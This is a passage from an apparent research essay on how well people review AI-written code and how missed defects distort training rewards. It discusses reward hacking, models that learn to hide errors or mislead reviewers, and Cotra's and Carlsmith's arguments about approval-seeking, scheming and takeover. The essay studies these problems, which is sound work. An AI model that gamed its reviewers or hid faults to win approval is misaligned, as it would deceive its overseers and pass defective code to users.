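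Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. The 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference overstates how much extra searching people did.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same overconfidence with a smaller task. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people could check a model's assertions and leave the much longer program to the computer. The experiment gave 86 Python programmers correct functions from HumanEval and asked whether a model's assertion described each one accurately. One of the functions was a sound version of the list function, with this faulty assertion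 (the names are changed):

```python
assert output == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and output.count(x) == 1])
```

If the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4], the correct output is [1]. The assertion keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error even though the output is correct.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion. At these error rates, a person's approval provides little information. If 10% of assertions were faulty, about 7% of those that people approved would still be faulty.

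Some assertions came with a model-written comment explaining them. Comments made no overall difference to accuracy, but people judged assertions less accurately when the comment was inaccurate or incomplete than when it was accurate. These flawed comments also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without a comment. When other programmers thought aloud during the task, many compared the assertion with the function's documentation phrase by phrase. That works badly on the faulty assertion above, because every phrase in "sorted unique common elements" seems to have a counterpart in the code. The results show that plausible assertions are hard to judge even when they are only a line or two long, but not how often current models write faulty ones, because the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the researchers left out trivial ones.

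### Automation bias

Participants in both experiments may have checked less because they trusted the machine, which is the automation bias that Spinellis warns of. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the system despite evidence that it is wrong. Most of the failures on the gym software look like omissions. The checks passed without any warning, and people stopped before testing anything that mattered. One participant said that when the test cases and the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The five cases in which participants had evidence of the defect in front of them and still accepted the code are closer to commission.

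However, neither experiment had a comparison group that reviewed the same code believing a colleague had written it. Decades before coding agents existed, the professionals in Basili and Selby's study missed many faults and overestimated how many they had found. People may find code hard to check and overrate how well they have checked it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* compares how people review the same code with and without a label saying that an AI tool generated it. Its 32 participants, practitioners from 20 organisations, reviewed four short files that people had written. The researchers labelled some passages and varied which ones between participants. Participants spent longer looking at passages when they were labelled, though they might have been expected to hurry through them if they trusted machine-written code more. The label added about 5 seconds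 (33%) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex passage of 25 lines, but made little difference for very short or simple ones.

The extra time may not have made the review more thorough. The eye-tracker also recorded how far people's eyes jumped, and the researchers took short jumps as a sign of careful line-by-line reading. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more carefully. Jump length is an indirect measure, since someone can think harder about a line without moving their eyes differently. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped people find them. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and fourteen participants used this prompt in their review. Some checked whether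 the code matched the prompt, so part of the label's effect may come from having a specification to compare with the code.

People's expectations of AI also affected what they looked for. Those who trusted it more tended to focus on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to focus on logic. A trusting reviewer could therefore spend extra time on machine-written code and still miss a functional defect.

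The results suggest that people are wary of AI-written code in general but easily satisfied in a particular case, especially when the result looks right. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, saw this in four software engineers at a company in the Philippines, who each used an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated while planning the task. As the agent worked and text filled the screen, two of them looked away, and another made the remark in the paper's title. At the end they checked the Excel file and paid little attention to the code. Afterwards none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did.

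That is very little evidence, from four people and one task with no planted defect. Someone can also check a script properly without remembering how many functions it has. But it helps explain how a silent defect goes unnoticed. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept correcting the agent until they were gone. If the output had looked right but the code had been wrong for some other folder of files, nothing in the engineers' way of working would have revealed the defect.

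All of these experiments used small programs. The gym tasks and the assertions each concerned a single function, the eye-tracking study used short files, and the Excel job was one script. Reliance on student participants seems to be less of a concern than in the older experiments. The eye-tracking participants and the four engineers were professionals, and the programmers who judged assertions came from a range of occupations. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed eight students and four professionals before their experiment, but they report the skills, not the jobs, of the 36 people who did the programming. In a large codebase, people would have more to read and more unfamiliar rules to apply, so their detection rates would probably be lower. But they might care more about code they had to maintain. One participant in the gym experiment admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt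 low-stakes.

### Would fewer defects make reviewers safer?

If models keep improving and faulty code becomes rarer, reviewers may become less alert, as the low-prevalence effect suggests. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this in programming. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But participants in the earlier interviews also said they stopped checking once an AI system had done well for a while. Two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment began with faulty code, whereas a good agent would give people much longer runs of success.

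Detection rates could also fall even if reviewers stay just as alert. For example, a change might contain ten defects, seven that tests would expose and three that they would not. A reviewer who finds 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second finds 6.8 defects on average, or 68%, and misses 3.2. If the agent runs the tests and fixes the first seven before submitting the change, the same reviewer, reading just as carefully, finds an average of 1.2 of the remaining three, or 40%, and misses 1.8. The detection rate is lower, but fewer defects reach users.

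Inattention by reviewers can do only limited harm. Participants in the gym experiment failed to fix 61% of the silent defects. If a better model wrote 40% fewer silent defects, slightly fewer would reach users even if reviewers found none, because only 60% of the original number would exist. In general, when the amount of code stays the same, cutting defects by more than the old detection rate leaves fewer undetected, however inattentive reviewers become. A smaller cut could leave more undetected if reviewers relaxed enough.

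The amount of code will probably change, though. If a model makes half as many mistakes per line but writes three times as much code, it produces 50% more defects. Reviewers who read all of it as carefully as before would also miss 50% more of them.

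## How much machine-written code people read

Participants in the experiments read the code because the researchers asked them to, but at work some changes join the codebase without any human reader. The share of defects that people catch therefore depends on review coverage as well as on how well they read:

share of all defects that people catch = review coverage × detection rate in the code they examine

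If people read 80% of changes and find half of the defects in them, they catch 40% of all defects. If they read only 30% and still find half of the defects in those, they catch 15%. These figures hold only if unread changes contain as many defects, on average, as the ones people read. A team that reads 30% of changes but picks the ones most likely to contain defects can catch far more than 15%.

### How fast output is growing

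*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, lines per change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to coding agents. Together, the two increases give about three times as many lines per developer (2.059 × 1.51), assuming both figures describe the same changes. However, the first figure covers only changes that people added to the codebase, while the second may also include changes from bots. If those are shorter, the growth is less than threefold. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

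In June 2025, another company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests each within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per engineer approached the target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled. The company let developers use AI tools without limit, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

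*Better Code, or Just Bigger?*, by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, uses data from many companies. It reports that full adoption of AI tools was associated with 113% more pull requests, and that AI-assisted pull requests were 18% larger. Together these would mean about 2.5 times as many lines, though AI may not have caused the increase, since busy teams may adopt it more readily. A preliminary version of a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard also used Jellyfish's data, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish's summary of the study, AI made coding faster without an apparent loss of quality, but business results hadn't caught up.

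Much of the extra code doesn't seem to become finished software. IT Brew reports figures from a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. If all those lines went into pull requests, the average pull request became about five times as long. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study itself, blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights for AI effort A and human effort H,

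output = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If A and H start out equal, doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and no increase in A can raise it by more than 26%. But human effort includes a lot besides review, such as deciding what to build, so reading time may not be the main constraint.

### When changes get larger

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in the same projects. The agents' pull requests changed slightly fewer lines and files on average, but the study rates both differences as negligible.

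The company figures mostly compare one year with another, and they include changes that people wrote with AI help. The open-source study compares agents with people over the same months, so it wouldn't show whether AI makes everyone's changes longer. Its average also reflects the easier work that people tend to give agents, and it hides differences between agents. Claude's and Devin's pull requests changed more lines than people's, while Copilot's changed fewer. About three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests in the wider dataset came from OpenAI's Codex, and the data end in November 2025. AI therefore seems to make changes larger at companies where it now helps with most of the work, but agents' pull requests in open-source projects weren't consistently larger than people's in 2025.

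Even where changes are growing, the typical one is still short. DX, a firm that measures developers' productivity, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. This 64% increase is less than the title suggests, and 72 lines is well within the 200 that SmartBear recommended. For typical changes, the number waiting for review may therefore be a bigger problem than their length. But the median doesn't show how long the largest changes are, and those may contain most of the lines.

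### Changes that nobody reviews

It is hard to measure how many changes go unread, because the records show only what people did in the review tool. Agarwal and colleagues built their theory of code review from practitioners' posts, and also collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 open-source projects that had received changes from agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same popular projects.

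| Study | What it counted | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no human review, mid-2025 | Over 50% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no human review, February 2026 | About 12% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% |
| Duma and colleagues | No recorded human part in the review | 69.9% | 69.2% |

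The two studies give very different figures even for people's pull requests, 14% and 69%. They sampled different projects, and Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if someone had approved it silently. The gap is too large for either figure to be a reliable estimate of review coverage in general. It is safer to compare agents with people within one study, and neither study shows people neglecting agents' changes more than their colleagues' by early 2026.

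The share of pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on which projects are counted. Across all the popular projects where agents had submitted work, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, even by an AI. In the projects where the sample also included people's pull requests, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. Comparing the 61% with the 35% would wrongly suggest that people were ignoring agents' work, because the two figures cover different sets of projects.

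Teams seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work unread, but unevenly. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates were only 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think teams were skipping review of the changes that looked least risky. Leaving tests unreviewed may be riskier than it looks, because a wrong test can let later defects through.

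What counts as a human review also depends on who counts as the author. Averaged across projects, the agents' merged pull requests divide up like this:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| At least one other person | 25.4% | 48.0% |

The shares with no review are higher here than in February 2026 because they cover the whole period and give every project equal weight. Independent review covers about 65% of agents' changes if the agent counts as the author, because the person who ran it is then an independent reader. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure is about 25%, roughly half the rate for people's changes. The participants who worked on the gym software were also checking code they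 had requested themselves, and they fixed 39% of the silent defects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at 42 busy open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests it came from a few prolific contributors. For "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, the review rate dropped below 30%.

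In a hypothetical project, nine people each submit 10 changes, and reviewers look at 80% of them. A tenth person submits 200, and reviewers look at 30%. The review rate averaged across contributors is 75%, but reviewers have looked at only 46% of all changes. The lower figure matters more for defects because unread changes are in the codebase no matter who submitted them.

### Silent reviewers

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with more than a third of people's. The difference of 12 percentage points could come from less careful reading or from agents getting simpler work. Reviewers may have read some of the pull requests without review comments closely and found nothing wrong, or discussed them in person or over chat. Someone working with an agent can also ask it privately for a correction.

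Quick merging is also ambiguous evidence of how much code people read. In May 2025 the median agent pull request in these projects took about 20 minutes to merge, while the median human one took about five hours. By early 2026 the medians had risen to two or three hours for agents and about eight hours for people. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could read more than 100 lines in 20 minutes.

A comment doesn't prove that someone has read the code, either. Duma and colleagues put "lgtm" ("looks good to me") in the same category as detailed criticism. They found that 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a style error, compared with 2% of those on people's pull requests. Some people must have read the code carefully before giving those instructions, but others may only have passed on an error message.

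At the company that doubled its output, people increasingly approved changes without comment as their workload grew, and within months AI reviewers covered more changes than people did. He et al. found that the rates of reverts (undone changes) and later fixes stayed flat. That is reassuring, though at a flat rate per change, twice as many changes still means twice as many reverts. Revert counts also omit defects that nobody has noticed. The flat rate could mean that tests and AI reviewers made up for less human reading, or that human reading had never caught many of the defects that lead to reverts.

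### Reading for design and intent

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company (evidently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work) about how code review had changed. Most survey questions went to only some of the respondents. Of those who compared their reviews with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% said they now concentrated more on things like design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this change because AI tools were fixing small faults before they saw the code, but others had too much to read. In the survey, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% said it had become easier.

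Less thorough reviews seemed more common among respondents than skipped ones. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. About a third said they did so at least half the time. Only 15% said that changes they wanted to review were merged without their review that often, with no clear change since AI arrived, though people may not notice every such merge. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another no longer had the patience to read line by line.

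These answers depend on memory, and only 9% of the people the researchers emailed responded. But if the answers are accurate, the number of changes with a human review overstates how much code people read. Suppose reviewers open 88% of changes, read half the lines in each closely, and find half the defects in those lines. They would catch 22% of all defects, although the records would list 88% of changes as reviewed. Reviewers who focus on design can catch a feature that nobody needs or a change that solves the wrong problem, but they are much less likely to catch the gym defect, in which "less than or equal to" should have been "less than".

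Reviewers have also lost a way of deciding where to look closely. Several interviewees used to read more lightly when they knew the author was careful. An author's reputation is less useful when reviewers can't tell how much of a change the author wrote or checked. One interviewee said every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's work.

### Whole codebases at once

Coverage can fall much further when agents write an entire program. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The original had about 535,000 lines. If the new version is about as long, reading it once in that time would have meant reading about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night. SmartBear thought that people going at half that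 speed had probably stopped looking at the code.

GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. Someone reading full time at 400 lines an hour could have read about 30% of the code in that period.

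When a team rewrites a program, it can check the new version against the old one by running both on the same inputs and investigating any difference. This requires much less reading, but it misses defects that both versions share and differences on inputs that nobody tries. A new feature has no old version to compare against, so someone has to decide what the right output is. The speed of these rewrites is therefore weak evidence that teams can safely leave other machine-written code unread.

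Some teams have given up human review on principle. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People then review none of the code, though they can still write specifications, choose tests and notice when the finished program fails. By contrast, guidelines from the software security group OWASP and the free operating system Debian require a person to review every change.

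### Choosing what to read by risk

Between those extremes, a team can spend its reading time on the changes most likely to do harm. Meta uses a machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score to estimate how likely each change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious problem in working software. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents.

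Suppose 100 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, and reviewers have time to read 1,000. A random 1,000 would include about 10 of the harmful changes, while the 1,000 that the model flags would include 60. If reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they read, they would stop 30 incidents instead of 5. Harmful changes would also make up 6% of what they read instead of 1%, which might help them stay alert if the low-prevalence effect applies to code. The other 40 harmful changes would go through without human review.

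Meta's RADAR system uses the score to decide which changes can do without human review. For most changes that AI tools generate, it works in three steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law. Meta's RACER tool, which sends an agent to do routine jobs from prepared prompts, faces a further check. Each prompt must have a record of 60 days without an incident, and few of its changes reverted.
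2. The risk score must be low enough. In one part of Meta, trusted prompts qualify if a change is among the safest 50%, while other AI sources must be among the safest 20%.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person.

Approved changes enter the codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. The rules are stricter for changes that people write. By default, only the safest 5% of these can skip the usual review beforehand, and many of them are still reviewed afterwards.

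RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Much of that difference must come from how the changes were selected. In the example above, the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents and the other 90% cause 40%, so a change in the safer group is already 13.5 times less likely to cause one. RADAR's changes also pass the fixed rules and, in many cases, a much stricter risk threshold. The low incident rate is good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer is as good as a person on the same code.

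Better evidence on that question comes from Meta's experts, who examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If they were right, skipping human review didn't lead to any more incidents. It may still have let through smaller defects, including maintainability defects, which rarely cause incidents.

Meta later relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that safety didn't suffer. But they give the revert and incident rates only for all 535,290 changes together, which could hide a rise after the threshold changed. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that other changes took several times as long to close.

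A score that predicts incidents is also likely to be weakest on defects that don't cause obvious incidents. If a fault gives some customers the wrong discount and nobody traces it to a change, the model's training data won't mark that change as risky. Similar changes could then be among those that no person reads.

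## How missed defects make rewards inaccurate

When a developer trains a model on reviewers' verdicts, the harm from missed defects depends more on which defects the reviewers miss than on how many.

### One verdict

Suppose reviewers approve or reject programs, and every faulty program has exactly one defect. Let f be the share of programs that are faulty, m the share of faulty programs that reviewers approve (their miss rate), and s the share of correct programs they approve. Then

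share of approved programs that are faulty = fm / (fm + (1 − f)s)

If 300 of 1,000 programs are faulty (f = 0.3), reviewers who miss 40% of the faulty ones (m = 0.4) and approve 90% of the correct ones (s = 0.9) will approve 120 faulty programs and 630 correct ones, so 16% of their approvals are false. If they miss 70% of the faulty programs instead, they approve 210 of them, and 25% of their approvals are false. Approving every program unread would raise this only to 30%.

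Rejections become less reliable too. The better reviewers reject 180 faulty programs and 70 correct ones, so 28% of their rejections are mistakes, compared with 44% for the worse reviewers. If models improved until only 5% of programs were faulty, only about 2% of the better reviewers' approvals would be mistakes. But because these reviewers would have much more correct code to misjudge, 76% of their rejections would be mistakes, and most of the penalties in training would fall on correct code.

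### Larger programs

A large program usually has several defects, and a reviewer who only has to approve or reject it needs to find just one. If there are n defects and the reviewer has the same chance d of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − d)^n

and the chance of finding them all is d^n.

| Chance of finding each defect | Defects present | Reviewer finds none and approves | Reviewer finds all |
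|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

If d, the chance that a reviewer finds each defect, stays at 50%, the reviewer is more likely to correctly reject a program with more defects. But if a larger program's size lowers d to 10%, the reviewer is more likely to approve it with five defects than to approve a small program with one. In both cases, the reviewer is less likely to find every defect in the program that has more of them.

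When a reviewer's time is limited, d, the chance of finding a given defect, is roughly inversely proportional to the program's length. Suppose the code has 5 defects per thousand lines, and in an hour the reviewer reads 400 lines and finds half the defects in them. The reviewer then finds one defect on average, however long the program is. The chance of finding none is 33% for a program of 1,000 lines, 36% for 10,000 lines and 37% for 100,000 lines. The approval rate therefore hardly changes with length, but a false approval lets through 5 defects in the 1,000-line program and 500 in the 100,000-line one.

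Reviewers' chances of finding different defects aren't independent, because someone who skims a program is likely to miss all its defects. If reviewers read half of all programs carefully (d = 0.9) and skim the rest (d = 0.1), they still find 50% of defects on average. But they approve 30% of the programs with five defects, ten times the 3% in the table.

Some evidence suggests that checking gets weaker as codebases grow, although it comes from tests rather than people. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking, in which a coding agent gets a high score without doing the job properly. Among the worst cases (the 90th percentile), the gap it uses to measure this grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The proposed explanation is that connections between a program's parts multiply much faster than the tests do. However, code length accounted for only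 about a fifth of the variation.

Approving or rejecting a whole program also stops being useful for training once programs are large enough. If nearly every attempt has a defect somewhere, a perfect reviewer would reject nearly all of them, and the rewards would barely distinguish one attempt from another. Raters then have to judge which attempt is less faulty, and their accuracy depends on how many of the defects they find. Suppose one program has 4 defects, another has 8, and a rater prefers the one in which they found fewer. If d, the chance of finding each defect, is 50%, the rater picks the better program 81% of the time, picks the worse one 7% of the time, and finds the same number of defects in both 12% of the time. If d is 10%, those figures are 43%, 17% and 40%.

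### Equal misses weaken the signal

Because training compares attempts with one another, false approvals do less damage if every kind of faulty code benefits from them equally. Suppose a model has two ways of approaching a task. One produces correct code with probability a, the other with a lower probability b, and reviewers approve the same share m of the faulty code from each. The first earns an average reward of as + (1 − a)m, and the second earns bs + (1 − b)m. The difference is

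(a − b)(s − m)

With perfect reviewers, an approach that is right 70% of the time earns 0.2 more than one that is right 50% of the time. With s = 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.1 when m = 0.4 and to 0.04 when m = 0.7. The better approach still earns more, so misses of this kind weaken the signal without reversing it. But telling the two approaches apart with the same confidence takes between three and four times as many attempts when m = 0.4, and 16 times as many when m = 0.7.

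Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached the same conclusion for GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task. They use J, a statistic known as Youden's index, for s − m. If p is the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, η the size of the training steps and σ the spread of the scores, then p changes at a rate of

−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

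When J is positive, wrong attempts eventually disappear, and a less accurate grader only delays this. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, wrong attempts become dominant. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors and found that the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as expected. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers judging assertions accepted 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the faulty ones, a difference of J = 0.23. A model trained on verdicts that accurate should still improve, at very roughly a quarter of the speed possible with perfect grading.

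Real training runs end, though, so a delay can leave a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, compares results from Rad's experiments at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6 when they were mostly false approvals, compared with 20.8 under accurate grading.

The experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) seems to show more tolerance for grading errors. A model's peak score was 0.892 when the grader wrongly accepted 5% of faulty programs and wrongly rejected 5% of correct ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. But the peak was still 0.781 when both rates were 50%, which makes the verdicts no better than coin tosses, so much of every score probably reflects what the model could already do or the use of its peak score.

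### Selective misses can reverse it

The result is different if some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose a program comes across something unexpected, such as a missing file. It can stop with an error message, or it can hide the error and carry on with an empty result. Say a model that makes its programs stop writes correct code 70% of the time, and reviewers catch 80% of its faulty programs because the failures are obvious. A model that hides errors is right 65% of the time, and reviewers catch only 50% of its faulty programs. If reviewers approve 95% of correct code from both, the average rewards are

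stopping: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725

hiding: 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.7925

Programs that hide errors receive more reward than programs that stop at them, although they are wrong more often. Among approved programs, 22% of those that hide errors are faulty, compared with 8% of those that stop. Training a model that initially writes both kinds of program would therefore strengthen its tendency to hide errors.

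The reviewers' average accuracy does not show this problem. Across both habits, they approve 95% of correct programs and 36% of faulty ones, so J is a fairly high 0.59. The problem can also occur with a smaller gap in visibility than in the example, because hiding errors earns more reward whenever reviewers catch fewer than about 69% of the faults it causes.

Gaps in experiments can be much wider. Participants who worked on the gym software fixed the defect that ignored refunds 75% of the time, but fixed the one that wrongly merged back-to-back classes only 8% of the time. If reviewers rejected code at those rates, a model that was right 70% of the time and otherwise made mistakes like the refund defect would receive an average reward of 0.74, while a model that always made mistakes like the merged classes would receive 0.92. These were the most and least visible of six defects, with only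 twelve participants each, so ordinary gaps are presumably smaller, but they would still often be large enough to outweigh a few percentage points of correctness.

### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the task or the answer. A reviewer who misses a defect because the phone rang makes a random error. A defect that 92% of people overlook causes systematic errors, even though nobody can predict which reviewer will notice it. Training averages over many verdicts, so a difference in the average verdict is enough to push the model in one direction.

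Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a computer can grade every answer exactly. They then put errors into the grader on purpose.

| Error in the grader | Effect on the model's true score |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
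| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the model behaved differently when using them. A model can begin with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but once every answer began that way, every answer scored full marks and the model had nothing more to learn from. To use the word "python", the model wrote something that looked like a Python program and invented its output. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader.

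To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculate a habit's conditional advantage, the average difference in true score between answers that show the habit and other answers to the same question. When the grader rewarded a habit that was common from the start, training usually stalled if the conditional advantage was positive and collapsed if it was negative. Rare habits with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the grader's mistake could strengthen them.

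A grader with a lower error rate didn't always produce a better model. In one test, researchers changed the grader to accept rough answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, apparently because training pushed them steadily in one direction.

Leaving out checks for unusual inputs could be a dangerous habit by these standards, because it is already common in machine-written code, it makes the code worse, and reviewers have trouble noticing missing lines. However, the faulty graders in these experiments rewarded a trigger word every time, and human reviewers usually aren't as consistent as a rule in a program. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

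### A model that aims at approval

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra argued that human error could produce a model that aims at the reward itself, which would be worse than one that has only picked up habits that happen to earn rewards. The essay describes an imaginary company that trains a very capable model with human feedback on many kinds of task, including programming, and takes only obvious safety precautions. The model comes to understand how its training works and what its raters do and don't know.

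Imagine two such models, one that tries to do what people intended and one that does whatever it expects them to rate highly. On most tasks, these come to the same thing. But sometimes a rater would give a higher score to a program that hides its errors, or to a report that plays down unfinished work, and then the second model earns more. If it finds such an opportunity on a share u of tasks, gains an extra reward g on each, and loses an average of k per task because it has to think about its raters, its overall advantage per task is

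ug − k

If opportunities arise on 2% of tasks, with a gain of 0.5 on each and no offsetting loss, the advantage is 0.01. This is small, but it favours the same strategy throughout training. Cotra's central claim is that honesty can at best tie with this strategy, which the essay calls "playing the training game", and does so only if training contains no opportunities that the model can recognise (u = 0 in the formula). The conclusion about AI takeover needs further assumptions about what such a model would do once people had less control over it.

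In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) agrees that careless feedback is likely to lead advanced AI systems to fake good intentions, but distinguishes several kinds of model that might result. One kind wants high scores for their own sake. Another, which he calls a schemer, pursues high scores now to gain power later. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level and goes through standard training on long, realistic tasks.

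Missed defects support the first possibility much more directly than the second. A schemer would try to score well even if its raters never made a mistake, because poor scores might lead developers to change its goals. Carlsmith also allows for models that do well in training without aiming at reward. A model may hide errors simply because training strengthened the habit, even if it doesn't know that reviewers exist. An increase in well-hidden defects is therefore weak evidence that a model is seeking approval.

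Critics of Cotra's argument could say that honesty is simpler than keeping track of what raters believe, so training would tend to find it first. In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra replies that a small benefit from simplicity is unlikely to outweigh a steady loss of reward. Carlsmith gives more weight to the disadvantage of extra reasoning, at least for schemers, and suggests that developers could increase it, for instance by putting models under time pressure. In the formula, the outcome depends on whether k is larger than ug, and neither has been measured. Better review would help in either case, because it lowers both u and g.

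### Shared blind spots

Cotra's argument depends on reviewers making systematic errors, and there is good evidence that they do. All of Dunsmore's students overlooked the loop that could skip items, and the security defects that reviewers missed in Chromium OS were mostly of different kinds from those they caught.

Employing many different raters may not make their errors cancel out. Cotra argues in the *Appendices* that a capable model could often guess what kind of person would judge its work, and that some tactics, such as flattery, succeed with nearly everyone. With code, a simpler problem is that a second reviewer reduces the total number of misses but widens the gap between the miss rates for visible and hidden faults, and that gap can reverse the reward. At the gym experiment's rates, a single reviewer misses ignored refunds in 25% of the programs that have them, while two independent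 reviewers both miss them in 6%. For the back-to-back classes, the share falls only from 92% to 85%.

### Does training pick up what reviewers miss?

Systematic misses harm training mainly when the model exploits them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model can do this. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore used the two easiest tests of each programming problem as a stand-in for human approval, and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing them. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

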